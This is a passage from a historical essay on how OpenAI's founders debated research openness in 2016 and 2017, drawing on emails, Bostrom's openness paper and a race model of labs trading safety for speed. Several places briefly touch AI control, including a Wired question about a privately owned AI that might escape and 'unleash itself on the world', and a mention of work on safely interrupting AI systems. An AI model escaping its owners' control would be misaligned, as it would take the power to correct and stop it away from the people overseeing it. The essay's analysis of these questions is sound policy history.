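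The founders may have read a blunter version of Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* than the one now on his blog. In a copy that another blog posted on 26 December 2015, Alexander asserts that a fast and dangerous takeoff is coming. In the current version, he asks what would happen if progress weren't slow and control weren't easy. If Alexander made that change after 2 January, Sutskever's "if" made his claim more cautious than the one he had read in the essay.

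Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". By "AI" he must have meant something like AGI, since OpenAI was already building AI in the ordinary sense. The sentence comes straight after the summary and reads as an inference from it, so the reason he gives for sharing less is a safety argument. He doesn't mention protecting a lead, pleasing investors or keeping discoveries from Google. He was writing privately to colleagues who would have understood such reasons, so their absence is some evidence that they weren't his motives. But he was also answering an email about safety, which would naturally have kept him to that subject.

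Sutskever's timetable doesn't fit the argument very well. Alexander feared that the basic principles were the hard part and that the rest might follow quickly. If so, a laboratory that shares its science freely until AGI is close will already have given away most of what Dr. Amoral needs, and it can't take back what it has published. A hard takeoff might also leave very little time to notice that AGI was close and change course. Sutskever's plan works better if AI develops slowly enough for researchers to see the danger coming.

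But Alexander had ended by asking for something quite similar. He hoped that OpenAI's leaders would have "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". He had no way of knowing that in the autumn Altman had privately proposed a board veto on dangerous releases. Sutskever argued for sharing less as AGI got closer, but he didn't suggest who would decide that it was near, or by what test.

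He then explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI "after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". This is benefit-sharing, a much narrower commitment than the one Altman had described to Levy a few weeks earlier, when he said that OpenAI's AI would "just be open source and useable by everyone" and that any work the group did would be available to everyone.

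Sutskever's definition of "Open" goes further than the safety argument requires. Alexander's reasoning supports withholding results that would help a careless group build something dangerous. Sutskever's definition would let a laboratory withhold any of its science, including a harmless but profitable technique, though nothing in the email suggests that he wanted to hide such techniques.

The definition also undermines the founders' theory that many AIs would keep one another in check, which works only if outsiders have capable systems of their own. People who receive only the benefits, and only after the AI is built, can't restrain whoever built it. OpenAI would then be the single powerful entity that Altman had warned Levy about, though with better intentions. Sutskever didn't mention this conflict. He may have thought that a nonprofit's good intentions were enough, or he may not have noticed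 it.

In the closing parenthesis that OpenAI left out of its 2024 post, Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, because it helped with hiring. The email therefore treats competition as a reason for openness and bases the case for sharing less on safety. People often suspect the opposite, that OpenAI used safety as an excuse for secrecy that was really about competition.

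The email is still unflattering, because hiring was the only reason Sutskever gave for open research. He didn't argue that it speeds up science or lets outsiders find mistakes, and he didn't repeat the founders' point about spreading power. If hiring was literally his only reason, OpenAI would have stopped being open once it no longer needed help with recruitment, even if AGI was still far away. He expected the need for recruits to fade as AGI came nearer, so the laboratory's later secrecy would look the same whichever change had caused it.

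Musk's "Yup" is harder to interpret. He could have been agreeing with the summary, the plan to share less, the new meaning of "Open", the remark about recruitment, or all of them. In 2024 OpenAI cited the reply to show that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The reply shows that he read a clear statement of that view and raised no objection. But he sent the one-word answer in five minutes on a Saturday, and may not have thought he was settling company policy.

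### A change of mind or an existing view

Sutskever may have decided that morning that OpenAI should become less open. Until then, his public position was that of the launch post, which encouraged publication without qualification. In his reply, he went straight from the essay's argument to the conclusion about openness. The released emails from before January don't include his views on withholding research, so they don't rule out a change of mind.

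Still, he didn't write like someone who had just changed his mind. He presented his definition of "Open" as what the word already meant, rather than as a proposal. He also called full sharing "definitely" right for the time being, which would be odd an hour after becoming alarmed about it. Musk accepted the whole message immediately, although it contradicted what he and Altman had been telling reporters. Agreeing that quickly would be easier if the founders had already discussed the idea. They had apparently debated the Dr. Evil problem before the launch, and Altman's proposed veto shows that at least one of them was willing to hold back dangerous technology.

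Most likely, the founders already accepted some limits on openness, and the essay gave Sutskever a clear argument for those limits and an occasion to write them down. The essay may also have changed which danger he had in mind. Altman's veto covered any technology that threatened humanity, while Sutskever described a specific route to disaster through a published system and a hard takeoff. Alexander was the obvious source for that scenario. Bostrom's book contained the idea of a fast takeoff, but he didn't publish his own analysis of openness, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), until later that year.

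Musk might have read Alexander's essay before Hassabis showed it to him. Hassabis wrote that he was sure Musk had seen it, and he had some reason to think so, because the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had donated $10 million in 2015, also published the essay under the same date as the original. If Musk had read it in December, it hadn't changed what he said in public.

### An argument from a rival

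Hassabis had a stake in OpenAI's decision. DeepMind and OpenAI had been competing for researchers three weeks earlier. If Musk had followed Hassabis's advice immediately, OpenAI would have lost one of the few advantages that helped it compete with Google's salaries. Published code could also have helped smaller competitors catch up with DeepMind.

But Hassabis also stood to gain from OpenAI's openness. DeepMind's researchers could use anything OpenAI published, and with Google's computers they could probably make better use of it than most. So self-interest doesn't fully explain the email, and he may well have meant what he wrote.

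Hassabis was passing on an argument by Alexander, a blogger with no laboratory to protect, so its origin matters less than what the founders did with it. Alexander wanted the careful team to stay ahead, but he never said which team that was. Hassabis could easily have seen DeepMind as Dr. Good and OpenAI as Dr. Amoral, a new competitor putting DeepMind's lead at risk. Altman and Musk could have read the essay the opposite way, since they had started OpenAI because they didn't want Google to get there first.

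Sutskever's plan to share less therefore addressed only the part of the argument that required the least sacrifice from OpenAI. The other part was about the race between laboratories. Alexander had heard from people in the field that competition was "heating up", and he suspected that OpenAI was a desperate move by people who thought they could no longer be both careful and fast. If several laboratories are racing, a new one adds to the pressure even if it publishes nothing. A later blog post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argues that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and that OpenAI's published results would help others join the race. Sutskever didn't address the concern about competition, and treated openness as something OpenAI could adjust while it kept competing.

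### What the exchange leaves out

The court document contains no reply from Altman or Brockman, although both received the forwarded email and Musk's "Yup". Altman's silence is more frustrating because he had made the strongest public promises about open source and had also proposed the board veto. He could have objected to Sutskever's message or pointed out that he had already suggested a way to carry it out. He may have done either by phone.

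Sutskever's email also contains no answer that Musk could have sent to Hassabis, who had asked for counter-arguments. Sutskever largely concedes the point about the long term, and it would have been awkward to tell a competitor that OpenAI planned to become less open and was sharing everything in the meantime to attract staff. The thread doesn't include the "other important considerations" that Hassabis mentioned, so it isn't clear whether he had a stronger argument than Alexander's.

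Alexander was puzzled by the founders' reasoning too. In the comments under *Should AI Be Open?*, he called it "very weird" that Musk was backing the project when he understood the risks so well. He has written about OpenAI many times since. In the passages collected in *Altman*, an online index to his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, he attributes OpenAI's founding to Musk's distrust of Google, and OpenAI's for-profit arm to the need for money. The lawsuit evidence he discusses there concerns the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. He doesn't mention the January 2016 emails or how Hassabis and Sutskever used his essay.

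## Bostrom's analysis of openness and OpenAI's public answers, 2016

On 21 March 2016, eleven weeks after Sutskever's email, Brockman sent Musk draft answers to two questions from a fact checker at *Wired*, which had interviewed him. The drafts said that OpenAI might not always share its research, and Musk approved them. The following month, Bostrom finished a long paper in which he also suggested that a laboratory might start open and close later. OpenAI's founders had already written down their policy, so the similarity does not show that he was its source. Bostrom was also more favorable to openness than people often assume.

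### Brockman's draft answers

The checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. In a reply included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would give away all the benefits either way.

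This is close to what Sutskever had written in January, but their criteria for withholding research differ. Sutskever wanted to share less as AGI approached, whatever the research was. Brockman's exception covers any dangerous technology, even one far from AGI, and leaves harmless research open even when AGI is near. Brockman's word "immediately" also suggests a delay, whereas Sutskever thought it acceptable not to share the science at all.

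Brockman left out recruitment, the only reason Sutskever had given for sharing. Few organisations would tell a magazine that they publish research to attract staff, but the omission made the policy look more principled than it had in private. Brockman justified openness by its benefit to the world, so readers who saw only his answer would have no reason to expect the openness to end once hiring got easier.

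The second question was whether OpenAI saw spreading the most sophisticated AI possible as humanity's best protection against a privately owned AI that might "unleash itself on the world". Brockman replied that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. That doesn't quite answer the question, which was about an AI escaping its owner, not an owner with bad intentions. The theory also conflicts with both his first answer and Sutskever's plan, because outsiders would lack OpenAI's most dangerous technology. Brockman added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

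Musk replied "Sounds good" six hours later. This is better evidence of agreement than his "Yup" in January, because Brockman had asked him specifically whether the answers matched what he would say. But the exchange doesn't seem to have changed how Musk himself described OpenAI. On 27 April, an assistant to the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd asked for a comment. Musk wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person" and that this was why they had created OpenAI, without mentioning any exception for dangerous technology.

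Cade Metz's *Wired* article, "Inside OpenAI", was out by May, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) linked to it in its newsletter. Brockman had written his answers for a fact checker, who might have used them to correct a sentence without quoting them. They are therefore evidence of what he was willing to say in public. By March, that included an exception to openness in cases of danger, which the launch post had lacked.

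### What Bostrom meant by openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom asked whether more openness would be good for the world, a different question from whether it would be good for a particular laboratory. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed his question directly.

Bostrom used "openness" without qualification to mean releasing all relevant source code as promptly as possible and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. No leading laboratory went that far. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published papers, sometimes with code, but Bostrom pointed out that even the most open of these groups could do more, for instance by letting outsiders follow their meetings through always-on webcams and microphones.

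In the near term, he thought almost any increase in openness was desirable. His long-term verdict depended on what a laboratory was sharing:

| What a laboratory shares | Bostrom's long-term verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms and source code | Possibly harmful in the final stages | Rivals draw level, so the leader can't afford to slow down |
| Data | Much the same as code | Many data sets matter for only one application, and some contain private information |
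| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Outsiders can use them and improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, values and governance | Good | Rivals have more reason to trust one another |

In the third row, openness about safety is good as long as it doesn't reveal too much about how to build the system. A laboratory that wanted to keep its methods private could stretch that condition to cover a lot of safety research, since it is hard to explain how to control a system without describing how it works.

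### The short-term case for sharing

The simplest argument for openness is that any number of people can use the same program or idea without using it up, so giving AI research away spreads its benefits at little cost. Bostrom expected the added benefit to be small because so much research was already public.

Over a few more years, openness could also affect the amount of research done. A company that can't profit from its discoveries may stop funding research. Bostrom thought some incentives would survive, because copying an idea takes time, which gives its inventor a head start, and a firm that gives away software can still charge for support. Openness also helps laboratories hire, and Bostrom thought it appealed especially to the most capable young researchers. He was writing about the field in general, but his description fits OpenAI's recruitment motive quite accurately.

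Bostrom distinguished a rule requiring everyone to be open from one laboratory's decision to be open. The rule might reduce investment across the industry. A single laboratory's choice is less likely to do that, although he cited an economic model in which charitable research displaces a larger amount of commercial research. On balance, he thought voluntary openness about basic research would probably speed up progress.

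Bostrom also thought faster AI progress would be good in the near and medium term. Road accidents were killing about 1.2 million people a year, and self-driving vehicles could eventually prevent most of those deaths. He took autonomous weapons, surveillance and job losses seriously, but didn't think they outweighed the likely gains.

In the paper, Bostrom agreed that a laboratory shouldn't release code for something like an autonomous weapon. But he noted that basic AI research usually isn't tied to one application, because it aims to find general ways of learning. A new training method may be useful to both a hospital and a weapons maker, and nothing about it marks it as "a potentially dangerous technology", so Brockman's exception may not cover it. A laboratory that withholds only obviously dangerous products will still publish most of what a careless developer would need.

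### Why a close race is dangerous

Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term. The control problem is how to design an advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people who gain power from such an AI use it for the common good.

Bostrom's main worry was that if everybody has the same algorithms and code, laboratories will differ only in their computers and data, and more of them will be close to the front. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a team with a two-year lead can do that work and still finish first, but a team with a three-month lead must skip it or let a rival finish first. He thought this would matter most if some of the safety work depended on the details of the finished system, because nobody could do that part in advance.

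Safety may also reduce performance. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to improve its safety methods or persuade others to hold back. In a close race, it would lose to a competitor with a faster, less safe AI.

Alexander had made a similar argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, but he relied heavily on a hard takeoff, in which AI might go from cow-level to superhuman intelligence in a month. Bostrom assumes only that whoever finishes first gains a large advantage and that a safety measure takes time or reduces performance, so his argument is harder to dismiss by doubting a hard takeoff.

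Bostrom was less worried that openness would speed up AI in general. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research, but it might also bring a well-controlled superintelligence in time to prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. He expected modest increases in openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of progress.

### The race model

Bostrom twice cited a mathematical model he had helped build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

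A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, *s*, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

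The case in which every team knows every other team's capability is the easiest to follow. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would abandon all its precautions if that let it win. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety at 0.4, which means running a 60% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When µ is at least as large as *e*, averaging over all possible leads gives:

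Risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ)

With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ = 2, this comes to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or about 42%.

If each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls to 33%. A capable team can be more cautious because it expects to be ahead. In this example, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3.

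If the teams don't even know their own capability, the risk is zero. A small cut in safety would improve a team's chance of winning by no more than the danger it adds, so both teams choose complete safety. The same formulas give these results for other values:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
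| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that knowledge could make the race more dangerous. In their model, ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge, though in the last row it is better for the teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case, a larger field makes a weak team taking big risks less likely to win.

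The last three columns represent what teams know about one another's progress, so they are not a scale from secrecy to open source. A laboratory could publish its test results and keep its code secret, or the reverse. Sharing code would probably change µ, by making the teams' capabilities more alike. If it reduced µ from 2 to 1 for two hostile teams, the risk would rise from 42% to 67% when everyone's capability is public.

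But Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that sharing technology or discoveries could reduce enmity by building trust. If sharing halved both µ and enmity, the public-information risk would return to exactly 42%. The model therefore supports Bostrom's concern about close races, but it doesn't settle whether openness is harmful, because that depends on how much trust the sharing builds.

The percentages aren't forecasts, and they depend on assumptions that someone could reasonably reject, including that extra safety always slows a team down and that nobody outside the race can intervene. But the model does help explain Bostrom's mixed verdict on sharing capabilities. In 2013 he and his co-authors thought that real researchers were close to the safest case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Publishing clear evidence of progress would help governments prepare,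 but laboratories would also learn how far ahead or behind they were.

### The founders' theory of checks and balances

Bostrom accepted part of the founders' case. He quoted Musk's remark to Levy about empowering as many people as possible and agreed that a closer race would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he called the idea that many AIs would keep one another under control "quite problematic".

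Having several AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will serve people. Bostrom wrote that the existence of many competing *Homo sapiens* did little to help the other human species that once existed. Openness might make the AIs more alike, because laboratories would build on the same code instead of inventing their own. A flaw in the shared design could then make them all fail at once. He added that if having several AIs did improve safety, it might be better for a single developer to build them all and balance their abilities.

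This is a strong objection to Brockman's second answer, which assumed that people who wanted to restrain a bad actor would control the agents. It is weaker when the concern is ordinary misuse. If people can control their AIs, a bank with a good one may well be able to defend itself against a thief with a similar one, even if both run the same code.

Bostrom also doubted that a world of many equal powers would be stable, because technology might eventually make attack much easier than defence. If a cheap engineered microbe could devastate the environment, every additional group able to make one would increase the chance that somebody did. He thought the world might be safer with some way of making decisions together, and that this might be easier to arrange if fewer groups had advanced AI at first. Such an arrangement could be a treaty system or a dictatorship, so he could oppose a takeover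 by a small group and still want fewer competitors.

In a footnote, Bostrom used a calculation to show how openness helps small groups compete with larger ones. Suppose a researcher working alone has a 10% chance of finding any particular key idea in a given period. A team of ten would have about a 65% chance. If AI needs only one new idea, the team is 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the individual. If it needs five and nobody shares anything, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely to find them all. If everyone publishes and only the final idea is missing, the team is again 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

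Bostrom called this too simple to be realistic, but it shows why a new laboratory might want the whole field to be open. OpenAI was a small group competing with Google, and it had more to gain from other people's ideas than Google did. It therefore had a competitive motive, beyond hiring, to encourage openness. That motive would weaken as OpenAI grew and had more discoveries of its own to protect.

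### Present people and future people

Bostrom's overall verdict depends on the ethical question of how much weight to give people alive today. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay would deprive tens of millions of people of the chance of a much longer life.

Suppose that superintelligence will save everyone still alive if it goes well and kill everyone if it goes badly. By a rough calculation, someone who counts only people alive today should then accept nearly one extra percentage point of risk to get it a year sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should accept hardly any extra risk, because a year's delay is trivial compared with the loss of everyone who might ever live.

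People who count only the present generation also have more reason to want a close race. The resources of an advanced civilisation could be so large that going from no share to a small one would matter far more to an individual than going from a small share to a large one. Openness improves the chance that everyone gets something. For people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, Bostrom thought a closer race would probably worsen both the control problem and the political problem.

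The founders never said in the emails which view they took. They wrote about humanity as a whole, which could fit either view. Two people could therefore agree with all of Bostrom's predictions and still disagree about whether OpenAI should publish its code.

### Open first, closed later

On 4 May 2016, O'Reilly's *Four short links*, a reading list for technologists, recommended Bostrom's paper with the comment "An argument for a closed-source singularity". The comment fits what Bostrom wrote about the last stage before superintelligence, but not his view of AI research in 2016.

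Bostrom reasoned that if advanced AI was still reasonably far off, the discoveries of the time would have spread by the time they became dangerous, whether or not anyone published them promptly. Publishing them promptly would therefore do little to make the final race closer. A project might get most of the benefits of openness early on and avoid the drawbacks by closing "at the appropriate time".

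This defends Sutskever's plan better than Sutskever had. The problem with the plan is that a laboratory can't take back what it has published. Bostrom answered that most of it would have leaked or been rediscovered anyway. But that answer works only if AGI is a long way off. If AGI were five years away, a major discovery published today might well help a careless rival in the final stage of development.

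He saw two other difficulties. If a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on its current openness as a promise to share the final result, and preventing a monopoly was one of the main reasons for openness. It may also be easier to go from closed to open than the reverse, because researchers might come to expect openness or the project might make commitments that it couldn't easily abandon. In that case, a project that starts open gives up a valuable option.

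Bostrom gave more direct advice in his January 2017 slides, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. He recommended "openness for now". For later, he wanted leading groups that trusted one another to coordinate or even pool their research, and to be able to withhold science and algorithms until it was safe to share them. He also wanted them to "credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence", to replace the assurance that openness could no longer provide.

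In the slides, Bostrom also made rough guesses about how far ahead of its nearest rival the leader would be. The lead might be a couple of years with little openness and a few months with a lot, and would be zero if everyone shared everything. He put question marks after the first two figures. If he was right, high openness would leave too little time for the six months of safety work in his earlier example.

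The version of the paper in the journal *Global Policy* included a short list of policy implications, in which Bostrom recommended partial openness that would let outsiders work on a project's safety and supervise its plans and goals. OpenAI's founders had written nothing so specific. Sutskever and Brockman promised to share the benefits, but neither said that outsiders would be able to check OpenAI's plans once it stopped sharing the science.

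Bostrom thought that letting outsiders in usually helps safety, partly because it is easier to fool yourself about whether your AI is safe than about what it can do. He allowed that an unusually altruistic and careful group might be an exception, since outsiders could make it less altruistic or careful. But he also saw that a laboratory could easily misuse this argument, and warned in a footnote that most groups would probably see themselves as such a group "whether or not they really are so".

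### Did Bostrom influence the policy?

Bostrom finished the paper in April 2016, according to the *Annual Review 2016* (2016) of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute he directed. He cited a blog post from 22 February, so he was still working on it then. By the time he finished, Altman had proposed a board veto, Sutskever had argued for sharing less, and Brockman had written his answers for *Wired*. Bostrom (2017) published the journal version the following February.

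An earlier draft could still have reached OpenAI. Bostrom thanked about twenty people for comments and discussion, none of them OpenAI founders. They included Muehlhauser, who had commented on Altman's blog drafts in 2015, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to a MIRI newsletter, Christiano had joined OpenAI as an intern by about June 2016. Either man could have passed on Bostrom's ideas, but there is no sign that either did before March. The acknowledgements also don't show who read a draft and who only talked to Bostrom.

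The answers don't seem to have been written by someone who had read Bostrom's paper. Brockman relied on the theory that many similar agents would keep one another in check, which Bostrom had criticised at length, and he did not reply to the criticism. His first answer could have come entirely from Sutskever's email.

The acknowledgements show a clearer connection to DeepMind. Bostrom thanked all three of its founders: Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. When Hassabis sent Musk the link to Alexander's essay in January, he mentioned "other important considerations" without explaining them. He may have had some of Bostrom's arguments in mind, or later suggested some of his own to Bostrom. Hassabis is therefore a possible link between Bostrom and OpenAI's founders, but no known document shows when he and Bostrom discussed openness or what they said.

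Staff at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute met DeepMind researchers every week in 2016 to discuss technical safety, and the two groups published a joint paper on how to interrupt AI systems safely. The argument that the leading developer needs a comfortable lead was convenient for DeepMind, which many people considered the leader. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but Bostrom also recommended openness for the time being and favored outside supervision of every laboratory's plans, including DeepMind's.

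There is better evidence of influence in the other direction, from OpenAI's launch to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom wrote that people had recently become interested in openness, named OpenAI as a laboratory that had made openness part of its brand, and quoted Musk to explain the case for spreading AI widely. His ideas had more opportunity to affect OpenAI later. In early 2017, for example, his institute planned a workshop on how bad actors might use AI, and people from OpenAI had agreed to attend.

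### Disagreement among safety researchers

In August 2016 Krakovna proposed separating technical information, such as papers and code, from strategic information, such as goals and timelines. She read Bostrom as saying that strategic openness was probably good in the short and long term, and that technical openness could become harmful by intensifying a race. Her summary is mostly fair, but Bostrom thought that openness about forecasts and timelines, which she counted as strategic, might also make a race worse.

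Krakovna thought leading companies should agree on joint guidelines for what to share, though she admitted it would be hard to check whether a company was following them. She also thought withholding all code was impractical, because researchers wanted recognition for their work and other scientists needed to replicate it.

Ben Hoffman was much harsher in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a blog post that readers were debating by early April 2017. He cited Bostrom's paper as a source on the dangers of sharing powerful technology, but he had no general objection to open research. He thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he was glad for OpenAI to publish it, but he complained that OpenAI attracted money and talent that could have gone to research on controlling superintelligence.

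Some commenters thought Hoffman had misunderstood OpenAI's policy. One wrote that Sutskever and Brockman had explicitly said they wouldn't release dangerous things in future, and that the mission statement on OpenAI's website discussed this. The same commenter saw little difference between OpenAI and DeepMind on openness, since DeepMind also published much of its work. Another had heard from people close to OpenAI that openness had become "a background value to be respected only as long as it is safe".

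Others disputed the idea of a two-way race, pointing out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber argued that DeepMind had done far more to start a race, because its program AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go and alarmed governments across Asia. He thought the best hope was to make progress on safety and give the results away.

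In the race model, with µ = 2, enmity of 1 and public information, a second team raises the risk from zero to 42%, while a sixth team raises it from 67% to 72%. By this measure, founding OpenAI would have been a serious mistake if DeepMind really had been alone, but much less harmful, though still harmful, if the field was already crowded.

Hoffman called what Sutskever and Brockman had said about dangerous research "strategic ambiguity", because OpenAI was promising openness to the public while reassuring people who worried about safety. The private emails, which he couldn't have seen, partly support his view. Musk approved Brockman's exception in March and left it out of his own statement five weeks later. But the emails also show that Sutskever had privately argued for sharing less, more than a year before Hoffman's readers were debating the point, so OpenAI didn't invent the argument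 to placate its critics.

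## Competition with Google and the cost of computing, 2016 to early 2018

From early 2016 Musk feared that OpenAI was losing to DeepMind, and by the summer of 2017 Sutskever and Brockman thought that catching up would cost more than donors were likely to give. These worries could explain a retreat from openness even without Alexander's and Bostrom's safety arguments. A laboratory that is behind has reason not to help the leader, and one that needs investors can't easily give away what they are paying for. In these two years the founders wrote a great deal about rivals and money but very little about publishing, and OpenAI went on releasing papers and code throughout.

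### Musk's fear of DeepMind

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote to Sutskever that DeepMind was becoming more likely every year to create "a deep mind". He guessed that within two or three years the chance would probably pass 10% but might not reach 50%. He asked for a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. OpenAI released the email in December 2024.

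Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He wrote that ideas came from top people and that big computer clusters mattered less. If he was right, openness helped OpenAI compete, because the freedom to publish attracted the people who had the ideas. Three days later, in an email that Musk's lawyers filed, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" without the best researchers. He proposed raising pay and didn't suggest keeping anything secret.

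By December 2016 Musk had begun to doubt that OpenAI should be a nonprofit. Field quotes an email to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, in which he worried that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up" and that making it a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move". His reason was that people there felt less urgency. He was writing to people outside OpenAI whom he had no need to persuade, so he probably meant it. OpenAI says its leaders realised only in early 2017 how much computing AGI would take, so Musk's doubts seem to predate the main argument that OpenAI now gives for changing the nonprofit.

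OpenAI was already looking for cheap computing in 2016. That September, Altman sent Musk proposed terms from Microsoft, under which OpenAI would get $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million. In return, OpenAI would try Microsoft's software and help promote it. Musk wrote that this made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. The proposed terms didn't require OpenAI to keep its research private, so it could then take a large company's help without becoming less open.

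### From scarce ideas to scarce hardware

Sutskever changed his mind about computing power over the next year. In an update to Musk on 12 June 2017, he wrote that a laboratory can use a large cluster either to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He thought 95% of progress came from big experiments. Until recently, researchers hadn't known how to spread a single experiment over hundreds of machines, so Google could run more experiments than a university but not larger ones. Now researchers could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

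His example was Dota 2, a video game that OpenAI was teaching a program to play. Each experiment on the one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and experiments on the full five-against-five game would need to be at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within a month or two. Musk told him to find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

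A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer memo, "The business of building AGI". He argued that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. In his view, breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of the details and can't improve it quickly, and if it takes less time, they just build a bigger model. He concluded that hardware speed limits what anyone can discover. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough machines, as physicists would with a big enough particle accelerator.

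His estimates of who had the machines were discouraging:

| Laboratory | GPUs | Compared with OpenAI's 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory | About 100,000 | About 167 times as many |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 | 25 to 33 times |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo | 8 times, counting only the rented ones |
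| OpenAI's target | 5,000 | 8 times |

Sutskever estimated that reaching 5,000 GPUs would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the following year. The $12 million works out to about $2,700 per additional GPU. At that price, matching Google Brain would have cost about $270 million, roughly double what the nonprofit ever raised in donations, based on totals OpenAI published in 2024. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, and he expected chips to get ten times faster every year for four or five years.

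The memo is the best single document for the competitive explanation. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to have the best results each year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". One way to do so, he wrote, was to get exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". Eighteen months earlier, he had warned about someone unscrupulous with access to an "overwhelming amount of hardware", but he now wanted OpenAI to have such an advantage. A careful laboratory with a big lead would have time for safety work, as Bostrom had argued, but Sutskever didn't give that as his reason.

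He also expected AGI fairly soon. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might be large enough for an "actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. That put AGI around 2023 to 2025. By his own rule of January 2016, OpenAI should have been planning when to start sharing less. This timetable also weakened Bostrom's defence of early openness, since discoveries from 2017 might still matter when AGI arrived. Sutskever's memo covered hardware, hiring and funding, but not what OpenAI should publish.

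### China and a "government project"

On 21 July 2017, nine days after the memo, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, calling this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied "100% agreed". He proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for AI research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date.

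Musk seems to have assumed that OpenAI would keep some valuable work secret, because a foreign government wouldn't need to do "whatever it takes" to get work it could download. He didn't say what he feared China would do with it, so he may have been worried about misuse or simply wanted to stay ahead.

The threat from China doesn't explain the first step in Brockman's plan well. A for-profit company can perhaps afford better security, but it isn't obviously harder to steal from than a nonprofit. The founders had also already been discussing that step. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons". The threat explains the last step much better. Governments know how to protect secrets, and one that took over an AGI project would almost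 certainly stop it from publishing freely. Brockman gave this step only three words and some question marks, though it would have been a far more drastic retreat from openness than the one Sutskever had described in 2016.

Musk finally decided to act on 11 August, when OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. He wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

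### Karpathy's case against open research

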